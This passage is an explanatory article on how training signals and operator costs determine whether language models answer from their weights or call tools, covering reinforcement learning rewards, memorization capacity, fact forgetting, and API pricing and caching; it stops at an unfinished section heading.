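# How training and calling costs determine whether language models use external tools or their own memory

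## Two ways a language model can produce an answer

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers also connect such models to outside programs such as search engines, databases and code interpreters. A connected model can answer in two ways. It can use its parametric memory, which is the knowledge or skill stored in its weights, or it can make a tool call, in which it writes a request, an outside program executes it, and the result is added to the text the model continues from. Training largely determines which of the two a model tends to use, and the costs that count in training often differ from those that the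 people running the model face.

Suppose someone asks in what year Upper Volta became Burkina Faso. A model answering from its weights writes "Upper Volta became Burkina Faso in 1984." A model with a search engine may first write something like this:

```
{"tool": "search", "query": "year Upper Volta renamed Burkina Faso"}
```

The search program returns a passage with the date, and the model then writes the same sentence about 1984, so a reader can't tell from the sentence whether the model used search or its own memory.

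Now suppose the question is 4,738 × 6,295. From its weights a model might write 29,845,710, which looks right but is wrong, since the product is 29,825,710. With a code interpreter the model writes a line of Python instead:

```
print(4738 * 6295)
```

The interpreter returns 29825710 and the model copies the number into its reply.

The wrong product above is invented, but real errors resemble it. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave small open models 16,991 multiplications and let them write only the answer. Qwen3.5-2B, a model with about two billion weights, got 56.4% of the multiplications right, but only 26.5% of those with two three-digit numbers. Its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, so such errors are hard to spot by eye.

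A model can also write out its working before it answers, still using only its weights. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-5 multiply numbers of up to 15 significant digits, including decimals, and forbade it to use tools. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 wrote about 21 tokens per problem and got 14.2% exactly right. With maximum reasoning, it wrote about 8,749 tokens per problem and got 97.8%. Kreitner and colleagues could not inspect the proprietary models or rule out a hidden calculator, so they treat such scores as upper bounds. Even so, the practical alternative to an interpreter for a hard multiplication is several thousand tokens of written arithmetic, because answering with minimal reasoning usually fails.

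### How a tool call works

A language model uses a search engine or an interpreter by writing a request, which a surrounding program called the orchestrator carries out. Lambert's *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents* describes the process. A developer first puts a description of the available tools into the prompt, including their names, what they do, and what arguments they take. The model generates text as usual until it has written a request in the agreed form. The orchestrator then reads the tool's name and arguments from the request, runs the tool, and appends the output to the context, which is the text the model conditions on. The model resumes generating, and the loop repeats until it writes a reply that contains no request.

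Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a simple version in *Search-R1*. Their prompt allows the model to write a search query between two markers if it lacks some knowledge, any number of times. When the closing marker appears, the software stops the model and sends the query to a retriever, a program that ranks passages by how well they fit a query. The retriever searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and the software pastes three passages into the context between two other markers. If the model has written neither a proper query nor an answer, the software inserts the words "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." The loop ends when the model answers or reaches a cap on the number of actions. The Wikipedia copy is a datastore, a body of text or records that is kept outside the model's weights and searched when needed.

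A model can still give a wrong answer when its tool makes no errors. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several leading models to add pairs of numbers of up to 100 digits. Every model without a tool became less accurate as the numbers grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution stayed much more accurate because it usually wrote a short Python script. Its remaining errors came from skipping the tool or miscopying the tool's output.

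### Retrieval by design, retrieval by choice, and text already in the prompt

Outside text can reach a model without the model deciding to fetch it. In the common form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the designer's software sends every question to a retriever and adds the passages it finds to the context before the model starts to answer. A user who attaches a document also supplies text directly, without a search. In both cases the model answers with useful text in its context, much as it would after a tool call, but a model can acquire a habit of calling tools only if it can choose whether to call them.

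Deciding when to search is also a separate skill from reading the results. Jin and colleagues tested a seven-billion-weight Qwen model on seven question-answering datasets, scoring it by the share of answers that exactly matched the reference. It averaged 0.181 without retrieval and 0.304 with RAG, which the designer had set to retrieve text for every question. Search-o1, a method that prompts the model to issue its own searches, averaged only 0.206. Reinforcement learning with the search engine in the loop raised the average to 0.431. The same kind of training without a search engine brought it to 0.276, so training alone explains some of the rise but not most of it.

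Tests that put a passage containing the answer in the prompt measure how well a model reads the passage, but not whether it would have searched for it. *NanoKnow* (2026) ran such a test on small models whose training text can be inspected. Supplying the passage multiplied accuracy on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, by 4.4 for the smallest model and 2.6 for the largest. The larger models gained less because they had memorized more.

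*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses separate sets of questions to score recall from the weights, answering with a search tool, and faithfulness to a supplied document. GPT-5 got 55.8% on the first and 77.7% on the second, while Claude 4.5 Opus got 30.6% and 73.2%. Because the questions differ, the gap between these scores is a poor measure of the gain from search. Measuring that gain requires testing a model on the same questions with and without search. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) did so for factual claims and found that search added between 27.0 and 42.1 percentage points, depending on the model. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4% of BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions, with all tools removed, and gained 49.4 points when it could search. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, three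 other models gained only 5.8 to 9.0 points from tools.

One plausible reason for the small gains on the exam is that many of its questions require working something out, not supplying a missing fact. A model that never learned the year in which a country changed its name can't recover it by thinking longer. But it can compute the product of two numbers given in the question if its weights contain a procedure for multiplying and it has room to carry it out, which is why GPT-5 improved so much when it could write at length. Some questions can be answered either way. In Lambert's example, a model can recite π to 50 digits from memory, with some risk of a slip, or write a short program and have an interpreter run it.

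How a model is trained heavily affects whether its weights come to hold a procedure. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small networks to multiply two four-digit numbers. Networks that saw only questions and answers got under 1% right, and a larger network did no better. A network that first saw the intermediate steps written out, with more of them deleted at each round of training, ended up getting 100% right while writing only the answer. The middle digits of the product are the difficult ones. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at zero, the product's digit at position $k$ depends on every partial product $a_i b_j$ with $i + j \le k$, through the carries. The failing networks learned the digits at either end but not the middle ones.

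### The three stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model reads a very large body of text and predicts the next token at each position. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which is large when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. The model has no tools to call during ordinary pretraining, so anything that helps it predict the next token must come from the preceding text or from the weights. Even Toolformer, an early model that learned from tool calls inserted into ordinary text, was trained on those calls only in later fine-tuning.

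Fine-tuning on examples uses the same loss on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of transcripts that show the behaviour developers want, including tool calls. According to Lambert, this is the stage where the model learns the format of a call and how to select the right tool. The model imitates the transcripts, so if every question in them leads to a search, it will tend to search on every question.

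In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times instead of copying a transcript. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. A checker gives each rollout a reward, a number that training is meant to increase. When a question has a known answer, the check can be simple. Jin and colleagues give a reward of 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. This is called an outcome-only reward because it depends only on whether the final answer is right.

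Group-relative training, usually GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, turns such rewards into changes in the weights by comparing rollouts for the same question. If the model makes $G$ attempts and they earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

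where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes every token that the model wrote in that attempt more probable in future, and a negative one makes them less probable, within limits on how far a single update may go.

Suppose a model tries the Burkina Faso question eight times. Twice it searches and answers correctly, and six times it guesses and gets the year wrong. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the two successful attempts have an advantage of about 1.73 and the other six about −0.58. Training makes all the tokens in the successful attempts more probable, including those of the search request, even though nobody told the model to search. If all eight attempts had been right, some with a search and some without, every reward would have equalled the mean, every advantage would have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing about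 searching from this question.

A rollout also contains the tool's results, which the model did not write. Developers normally leave these tokens out of the loss, which is called masking. The results stay in the context and influence what the model writes next, but training does not teach the model to reproduce them. Lambert's reason for masking is that the model should not learn to predict the external system. Masking also improves scores. Jin and colleagues' average of 0.431 comes from a run with masking and PPO, an older method than GRPO, and the same set-up without masking reached 0.343. The gap was much smaller in *ZeroSearch* (2025), where a three-billion-weight Llama model averaged 36.07 with masking and 34.53 without. *MaskSearch* (2025) applies the mask both in fine-tuning on examples and in reinforcement learning. With the tool's output masked, these two stages teach the model to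 call the tool and use its results, but do little to store the retrieved facts in its weights.

### Costs to the operator and costs in the training signal

Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for leaving mental work to an outside aid, as when a person writes down a telephone number instead of memorizing it. People do this partly to save effort. For a language model, calling a tool has a downside only to the extent that training penalizes the call.

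The operator (whoever runs the model) spends money and time to produce an answer. *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) approximates the cost of a plain model as $\alpha N_{\text{tok}}$, the number of tokens it generates times a cost per token. For a model with tools, it adds the cost of each tool call and similar terms for access to an external memory and for retries. Tool calls also cost money during training. According to *ZeroSearch*, about 64,000 Google queries over roughly twelve hours of training cost $586.70, while using a three-billion-weight model to imitate the search engine cost $17.70.

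None of these sums changes a model's behaviour by itself. Under an outcome-only reward, a correct rollout with one search and a correct rollout with nine both earn a reward of 1, so they have the same advantage, even though the operator has paid for nine times as many searches in the second. Jin and colleagues trained a model with this kind of reward, and it called the search engine more often as training went on. If the reward deducted 0.05 for each call, the same two rollouts would earn 0.95 and 0.55, and training would favour the first. *AI-SearchPlanner* (2025) takes this approach. Its training counts search calls and aims to reduce planning cost while raising accuracy.

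Training can penalize tool calls indirectly as well as through an explicit deduction from the reward. Under a cap on actions, a rollout that uses all its actions without answering earns nothing, because the checker has no answer to match. Developers can also choose fine-tuning examples with few needless calls, which the model learns to imitate. Pretraining instead penalizes missing knowledge, since the model has nothing to consult and its prediction error rises for each fact its weights don't hold.

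## What it costs to store knowledge in the weights

A model's weights have a fixed capacity, so they can store only a limited number of facts. How much space a fact needs depends on how many values it could have. A birth date takes more space than a continent of birth, because there are thousands of possible dates and only a handful of continents.

In *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) use this idea to find the smallest model that could memorize a given set of facts. They define a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person's name, "birthplace" and "Germany". They count the facts as learned if the model gives the right value for every name and attribute without a tool.

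### The counting argument

Suppose a model has $P$ parameters (weights) and each takes up $b$ bits. The weights then have at most $2^{bP}$ different settings, so there are at most that many different models.

Next, count the sets of facts that the model might have to learn. If attribute $a$ has $|V_a|$ possible values, the number of possible records for one person is the product of these numbers over all the attributes. For $|N|$ people, it is that product raised to the power $|N|$. Two different sets of facts disagree about at least one value, so no single setting of the weights can be right about both. Each set needs a setting of its own, which means that

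$$2^{bP} \ge \Big(\prod_a |V_a|\Big)^{|N|}$$

Taking logarithms to base 2 and dividing by $b$ gives the bound:

$$P \ge \frac{|N|}{b}\sum_a \log_2 |V_a|$$

Twice as many people therefore need at least twice as many parameters. Houliston and colleagues use four attributes in their experiments:

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | 7 | 2.81 |
| Birth date | 16,800 | 14.04 |
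| Current address | 213 | 7.73 |
| Occupation | 100 | 6.64 |
| Whole record | | 31.22 |

A person's record therefore takes about 31.2 bits, or 7.8 bits per fact on average, and the birth date accounts for nearly half of the total. If each parameter holds 2 bits of knowledge, storing a fact takes 3.9 parameters on average, and storing a person's record takes 15.6. A million records would take 15.6 million parameters.

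If $b$ were 16, the number of bits computers often use to store a parameter, the minimum would be about half a parameter per fact. Houliston and colleagues suggest using 2 because trained models seem to hold about 2 bits per parameter. Even then, the bound only identifies models that are too small. It ignores whether training can find the right weights (optimization) and how many examples training needs (sample efficiency). In their experiments, small networks needed about 8.1 parameters for each additional fact to reach 95% recall, roughly twice the 3.9 calculated above. They also prove that a model with access to a database can avoid this growth in parameters, since its weights only have to store how to write a query.

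### How many bits a parameter holds in practice

The figure of 2 bits comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented up to twenty million people, gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work, and wrote biographies in ordinary English. They then trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on only these biographies. Because they had drawn the values at random, they knew that each biography contained about 47.6 bits of information, excluding the name.

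To find out how much of this a model had learned, they measured its loss on the names and values and ignored stock phrases such as "was born on". The loss shows how much uncertainty remains. Suppose a model first has to choose among 300 universities, and after training its loss is what it would be if it were choosing evenly between three. It has then learned $\log_2(300/3)$, or about 6.6 bits, of the 8.2 bits needed to name the university. Allen-Zhu and Li add up these gains and divide by the number of parameters:

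$$R = \frac{N}{P}\left(\log_2\frac{N_0}{m_1} + \log_2\frac{S_0}{m_2}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of people, $N_0$ is the number of possible names (160 million) and $S_0$ is the number of possible records. After training, the model is still in effect choosing among $m_1$ names and $m_2$ records, where $m_1$ is $e$ raised to the model's average loss on the name and $m_2$ is $e$ raised to its average loss on the record.

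Across models of one million to half a billion parameters, the best ratios were between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter. A model with one parameter for every 1.8 bits in the data learned nearly everything. At that size, storing data on ten million people, at 51.6 bits each including the name, takes about 287 million parameters. Models built like LLaMA and Mistral, two later designs, had ratios similar to the best ones. Compressing the trained weights to 8 bits each did no noticeable harm, but compressing them to 4 bits lowered the ratio to 0.7.

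Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a seven-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits of knowledge, or two bits per parameter. They believe this is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together. That comparison is less certain than the two-bit ratio, because it depends on a guess about how much knowledge is in some 20 billion words of real text.

Other set-ups give different ratios. In *How much can language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues removed everything a model could learn as a general pattern and measured how much of the rest it could memorize. They report about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) used the same approach on two-layer networks that learned random answers to short equations, and found only 0.785 bits per parameter. The average fact in the table above would need 2.2 parameters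 at the first ratio and 9.9 at the second, so the estimate of 3.9 is good to within a factor of two or three.

Researchers also disagree about whether capacity grows linearly with model size. Lu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that memorizing all of Wikidata, a large public database, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes over the data, according to the summary in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) argues that such studies tuned their models too little and stopped training too early, so the models never reached capacity. It reports that standard transformers, the type of network behind nearly all of these models, store substantially more than the linear rule predicts.

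If that result holds, each fact takes fewer parameters than the older estimates suggest, but that number can't keep falling. By the counting argument, a model with 16-bit parameters still needs at least about one parameter for every two independent facts of 7.8 bits each. The number of stored facts can therefore grow faster than linearly with the parameter count only until the model gets near that limit. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) proves that a transformer block can store $F$ facts using a number of parameters proportional to $F \log F$. The counting argument gives the same rate when the number of possible values grows along with the number of facts. The proof builds the weights by a formula, and layers built this way needed up to three times as many parameters as trained layers that stored the same number of facts.

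### How often a model must see a fact

Storing knowledge in the weights takes computation as well as space. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 2 bits per parameter after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures. An exposure is one appearance of the fact in any wording, so a single pass over the training text can contain many of them. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that one pass over Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, might mention the capital of the United States a million times. In their own experiment, training with 1,000 exposures to facts about each of ten million people took eight and a half days on 64 A100 processors.

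Varied wording matters too. A model that repeatedly saw a single biography of each person stored nearly as many bits as before. But Allen-Zhu and Li had found earlier that a model trained this way can recite the text and still answer almost no questions about it.

Memorizing also gets slower as a model fills up. Song and Ye counted how many passes their networks needed to get 99% of a set of random answers right. The average was close to

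$$T \approx 12.07\, e^{11.1 f}$$

where $f$ is the share of the model's capacity that the data would occupy. By this formula, data that would fill a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 passes, and data that would fill half of it takes about 3,100. The formula is a fit to small networks, with no derivation behind the exact numbers, and the data never filled much more than half of the capacity. Still, it is one reason why a larger model memorizes the same facts in fewer passes.

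Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked how a model learned facts from similar invented biographies. The model had 44 million parameters outside its embeddings (the part that turns tokens into numbers). It quickly learned which values were common, such as the cities people often came from. Its loss on the facts then stopped improving for a long time, at the level achievable from general statistics alone, without information about any individual. The model began to connect people with their own birthplaces and employers only after this plateau. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

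During the plateau, the model was developing the attention patterns it needed for recall. Attention lets a transformer use information from earlier tokens, and to recall a birthplace the model has to use the person's name. Until it does, training on its errors does little to correct what it has stored under that name. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by training a new model with attention patterns copied from one that had already passed the plateau, and the new model had no plateau.

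When some people appeared much more often than others, the plateau became shorter, because the model could develop its recall on the frequent ones. The rare people then took longest to learn. The best schedule was to train on a small group first and then on everyone equally.

### Facts that text seldom mentions

Ordinary text mentions many people and places only a few times. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2023) describes the difficulty models have in learning these rarely mentioned facts, known as the long tail.

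Allen-Zhu and Li reproduced part of the problem in a controlled experiment by mixing useful biographies with junk text, which made up seven of every eight training tokens. The junk reduced the amount of useful knowledge the model stored, and the reduction was larger when the useful facts were rarer. Compared with training without junk, the amount fell by a factor of 20 with 100 exposures to each useful fact, by a factor of 3 with 300 exposures, and by a factor of 1.3 with 1,000.

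One likely reason is how pretraining scores a model. A fact the weights don't hold adds to the loss each time it appears in the text. When room in the weights or training time is short, storing a fact that appears a thousand times therefore lowers the loss much more than storing one that appears once. The training signal does account for missing facts, but only in proportion to how often the text mentions them, and a user may need a rare fact just as badly as a common one.

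Allen-Zhu and Li found a simple partial remedy. They put a special token in front of every useful passage, much as a developer might put "wikipedia.org" in front of each Wikipedia article. This cut the loss from 20-fold to twofold, even though they gave the model no indication that the token marked better text.

### Changing a fact and using a new one

A developer can correct a database record by overwriting it, but to correct a fact in the weights they have to train the model again, which changes weights that other facts rely on. Zucchet and colleagues saw this effect when they fine-tuned their model on new people. Within the first few hundred steps, the model lost much of its knowledge about the old people and learned very little about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new data helped but didn't prevent the initial drop. The attention patterns stayed stable throughout, and a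 simple network with no attention showed the same behaviour. The damage is therefore probably in the feed-forward layers, the part of a transformer that stores much of the link between a name and its facts.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test of adding facts one by one. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, on twenty invented facts in sequence, starting each round from the weights left by the previous one. Most of the facts contradicted what the model had already learned about the world, so the task resembles revising an old fact. One was that an imaginary metal, Zorvathine, melts when it gets colder than −10 °C.

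They compared two kinds of training data. The first repeated the same statement in two fixed formats. The second had 24 varied examples, which reworded the fact, asked and answered questions about it, gave a consequence of it or contrasted it with common knowledge. The test questions were new in both cases. Some asked for the fact itself, and others required the model to use it, for instance by deciding whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen. A strict grader accepted only the right conclusion, which in this example was that the container would melt. A lenient grader also accepted an answer that merely stated the fact.

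The difference between the two grades shows how often a model can recite a fact that it can't use. After training on a single fact, this gap was 26 to 28 percentage points with repeated statements and 3 to 4 points with varied examples. Qwen3-8B, which is twice as large, gave similar results. Training eight times longer on the repeated statement did not consistently improve results on the questions that required using the fact.

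Once the model had learned all twenty facts, the researchers asked it again about the first nineteen. After training on repeated statements, it answered 1% of the questions correctly by the strict standard, compared with 46% after training on varied examples. On a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%. The researchers also tried distillation, in which the model learns to match the output of a copy that has the fact in its prompt. This kept between 13% and 31%, depending on the version.

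The wording of the later facts mattered most. In a separate experiment, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten more, and varied the two kinds of data independently:

| Training data for the first fact | Ten later facts as repeated statements | Ten later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The numbers are strict accuracy on the first fact, measured at the end. Teaching the later facts carefully protected the first one, but teaching the first one carefully did not. The wording may not be the whole explanation, because repeated statements also moved the weights further, and larger weight changes generally cause more forgetting. The experiment didn't control for the size of these changes.

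The model still partly retained some of the facts it had forgotten. Even when it got every question about a fact from the repeated-statement runs wrong, it gave the original statement a higher probability than before it had learned the fact. A median of 69% of the increase remained. In about 70% of its wrong answers, the model gave details from a fact it had learned later. New facts seem to have interfered with old ones without fully erasing them, though O'Neill and colleagues did not show that the old ones could be recovered.

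Even with the better method, training the model on twenty facts with varied examples lowered its average score on 100 unrelated items, mostly school mathematics and general knowledge, from 81.0% to 62.3%. Yet it could still use text in its prompt fairly well. On questions that required using one of the earlier facts, it got about 46% right from its weights and 77.4% right when the prompt stated the fact. A search tool or a database also supplies text through the prompt, and a correction to the stored text reaches the model without any training.

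The test was small, with only twenty facts and models of this size, and retraining a model on a large, mixed body of text would probably do less damage. But this retraining costs much more than changing a line in a database.

### Why rules and related facts take less room

The counting argument assumes that facts are independent, so that knowing one doesn't help you guess another. Real facts often depend on each other. Suppose ten members of a family all share a birthplace, an address and an occupation. The model can store those three values once for the family, using 17.2 bits, and then store a 14.0-bit birth date for each person. The average is about 15.8 bits per person instead of 31.2.

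Houliston and colleagues tested this by making some values in their data depend on the family name. The more values depended on it, the fewer parameters their networks needed to recall the data. The bound predicts this, because there are fewer possible sets of facts to tell apart when relatives must share those values.

A rule reduces storage further, because it determines every value. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers. If their products were arbitrary numbers of up to eight digits, a table of them would hold about 2.2 billion bits, and a model storing 2 bits per parameter would need more than a billion parameters to hold it. But one short procedure produces all the products, so a model that has learned it doesn't need the table. The small network that Bai and colleagues taught with written-out steps multiplied such numbers without a mistake. No procedure produces a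 list of birth dates, so a model has to store each one or look it up.

Training doesn't always find the most compact form of a rule. Song and Ye measured this with division modulo a prime number $p$. Here, $a$ divided by $b$ is the number that, when multiplied by $b$, gives a product that leaves a remainder of $a$ after division by $p$. With $p = 7$, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10 leaves a remainder of 3. They trained networks on half of the possible problems for a given prime and tested them on the other half.

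For $p = 113$ the networks were trained on 6,328 problems, half of the total. Memorizing that many arbitrary answers would take about 43,000 bits, or about 55,000 parameters at the 0.785 bits per parameter that Song and Ye had measured. The smallest networks that solved nearly all the problems, including the half left out of training, had slightly fewer parameters than that. They were too small to memorize even their training problems, so they must have learned some of the structure of division. They were still far larger than a program for the same task would be.

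Somewhat larger networks had enough room to memorize the answers, but many of them learned the rule straight away because it took fewer passes than memorizing. Even larger networks memorized quickly and got the training problems right well before they could solve new ones.

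## What a tool call costs

Once a model has stored a fact in its weights, it can use that fact in any number of answers for little more than the cost of generating the words. A tool call takes up little room in the weights, but whoever runs the model pays each time for the tokens in the request and the result, and for the tool itself. They also have to wait for the result and bear the consequences when the tool fails or returns something misleading.

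### Tokens, fees, delays and failures

Reading the result of a tool call usually costs much more than writing the request. Providers charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. In November 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Pricing* page and OpenAI's price list. At those prices, a 40-token search request costs 0.04 cents to write. An average web page, which Anthropic puts at about 2,500 tokens, costs half a cent to read, and a research paper of about 125,000 tokens costs 25 cents.

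Making tools available also adds tokens to the prompt, even if the model never calls them, because the prompt includes their descriptions. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, offering any tool adds 286 tokens of general instructions, plus each tool's description. Anthropic's set of tools for operating a web browser adds about 6,600 tokens each time the model runs.

Anthropic and OpenAI both charged $10 per 1,000 hosted web searches in November 2026, or one cent each, plus the price of the tokens in the results. Google charged $14 per 1,000 search queries in October 2026, after a free allowance. OpenAI also offers an older search tool for models without extended reasoning at $25 per 1,000 calls, including the tokens in the results.

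Providers charge for code execution by time. Anthropic gives each organisation 1,550 free hours a month and then charges $0.05 per hour, with a minimum of five minutes. Code execution is free in requests that include its current web search or web fetch tools. OpenAI runs code in isolated environments called containers, and charges $0.03 for a 20-minute session in the smallest and $1.92 in the largest. Several calls can share a session, so a second multiplication in the same session adds only the cost of its tokens.

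The model usually can't continue until the tool responds. *Speculate While You Reason* (July 2026) describes this waiting as a substantial part of the time agents take, and trains a model to predict its next call so that the software can run it early. A correct prediction hides the delay, but a wrong one leaves the operator with a result the model doesn't need. Paying for a faster model helps less. Anthropic's fast mode doubles the token prices of Claude Opus 5.5 for up to 2.5 times the writing speed, but a slow website takes just as long to respond.

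Failed calls also cost money and add delay. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $q$, and the model retries until one works, it makes $1/q$ attempts on average, or 1.25 when $q = 0.8$. Anthropic doesn't charge the search fee when a search ends in an error, but the operator still pays for the failed request's tokens. A search that returns a misleading page counts as a success, so the operator pays the full price and may also get a wrong answer.

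### Why one result costs more on every later turn

A turn is one run of the model, from reading the context to writing a request or an answer. On every turn, the software sends the model the whole context, including the results of earlier calls, so a long result adds computation to every later turn.

Suppose a task takes ten turns and a 2,000-token result arrives at the end of turn 2. The model reads it on turns 3 to 10, which is eight times, so it adds 16,000 input tokens. In general, a result of $R$ tokens that arrives at turn $t$ of $N$ adds

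$$R(N - t)$$

input tokens if the provider processes everything afresh each time. At $2 per million tokens, the result in the example costs 3.2 cents, more than three times the fee for a search. If the result were the 125,000-token research paper instead, it would add a million input tokens and cost $2.

The total grows even faster when every turn adds a new result. With one call per turn, $n$ results of $R$ tokens each add $R\,n(n+1)/2$ input tokens. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three versions of a 27-billion-parameter model answered the same question correctly with 15, 7 and 3 calls. If each result were 2,000 tokens long, 15 calls would add 240,000 input tokens, 20 times the 12,000 that 3 calls would add.

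Many of these calls seem to be unnecessary. Ye and colleagues examined 221 attempts by two Qwen3.5 models at GAIA, a set of long tasks that require tools. They labelled a call removable if deleting it or merging it with its neighbour would leave the answer's chain of evidence intact. They found that 68% of all calls were removable, and 82.8% of the attempts contained at least one. Typical examples were searches for facts already confirmed and repeats of an earlier call, which sometimes continued until the model reached its call limit. The percentage depends on judging in hindsight what the answer needed, and a model in the middle of a task can't always predict which search will be useless.

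### What prompt caching saves

With prompt caching, a provider saves its processing of text the model has already read and reuses it on later turns if the text up to that point is unchanged. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and 0.05 times the normal price to read it back.

In the ten-turn example, the provider stores the 2,000-token result on turn 3, at the price of 2,500 normal tokens. The seven later readings cost as much as 100 normal tokens each. The total is equivalent to 3,200 tokens instead of 16,000, a saving of 80%. The table gives the cost of the same result for several models at November 2026 prices:

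| Model | Price per million input tokens | No caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | 0.16 cents | 0.04 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | 3.2 cents | 0.64 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | 6.4 cents | 1.28 cents |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | 12.8 cents | 2.28 cents |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | 16 cents | 3.9 cents |

A search fee adds one cent in every row. For the cheapest model, the fee is much larger than the token cost, with or without caching. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the tokens cost less than the fee only with caching. For the three most expensive models, the tokens cost more than the fee even with caching.

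Caching also makes long chains of calls less expensive. At the price of Claude Sonnet 5.5, caching would reduce the cost of the results from 48 cents to 9.6 cents for the 15 calls above, and from 2.4 cents to 1.56 cents for the 3 calls. The longer attempt would then cost about six times as much in tokens as the shorter one, instead of 20 times. If all the calls were searches, fees would add 15 cents to the longer attempt and 3 cents to the shorter one, so calls that return nothing useful would remain expensive.

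Caching saves less if more than five minutes pass between two turns, perhaps because a tool is slow. The stored text expires, and the next turn includes a charge for storing the whole context again. One such gap raises the cost of the 2,000-token result from the equivalent of 3,200 tokens to 5,600. Anthropic also sells one-hour storage at twice the normal input price, and Google charges by the hour for keeping text stored. If the model reads a result only once before it answers, storing it costs more than leaving it uncached.

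### Paying for calls during reinforcement learning

An operator pays for one attempt at a question, but reinforcement learning requires several attempts at each. With eight attempts per question and three searches per attempt, one question takes 24 searches, which cost 24 cents at current fees. One pass through 50,000 questions would take 1.2 million searches and cost $12,000 in fees alone. Jin and colleagues avoided search fees by using their own copy of Wikipedia, but they still had to run the retriever and could only train on what that copy contained.

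Some of this spending teaches the model nothing, because a group of rollouts that all earn the same reward leaves the weights unchanged. If the model answers correctly with probability $p$ and makes $G$ independent attempts, this happens with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The probability that all eight attempts are correct is below 1% for a question the model gets right half the time, and about 66% for one it gets right 95% of the time. Very hard questions can also give reinforcement learning little to work with, because every attempt may fail. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) describes training on mathematical problems with 16 attempts at each, where problems with no correct attempts remained difficult for this reason.

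Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, measured this waste while training two small Qwen models to call tools. Up to 80% of the prompts gave no learning signal, even though, for one of the models, they had already removed prompts that were much too easy or too hard. If 80% of the questions in the search example also gave no signal, a developer would need five questions on average to find one that changed the weights, which means 120 searches and $1.20 in fees.

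Their first remedy was to skip a prompt for a while once all its rollouts had been correct. This works because a solved prompt usually stays solved. For most of training, the chance that all its rollouts would be correct again in the next pass was above 80% for single requests and above 90% for longer conversations. The rule keeps prompts that the model always gets wrong, so the model can still learn from them if it eventually finds a correct answer.

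Updating the weights also took a lot of computation, three to five times as much as generating the rollouts. Liu and colleagues reduced this by generating a full group of rollouts but training only on those whose rewards differed most. With rewards of 0 and 1, for instance, they might keep two correct and two incorrect attempts out of eight. Together, the two changes let training reach comparable performance 1.7 times as fast on single requests and 2.6 times as fast on longer conversations.

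The ratio of updating time to generating time may be very different for a model that searches the live web. Liu and colleagues split conversations into steps and trained on one step at a time, so a rollout didn't have to wait for a series of real tool calls. In a full rollout, each search delays the text that follows. The processors can work on other rollouts in the meantime, but if the weights change only after every rollout has finished, the last few slow ones leave most of the processors idle. On a machine with eight processors, 30 idle seconds per processor per update would add up to about 33 processor-hours over 500 updates.

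### Replacing the search engine with a simulation

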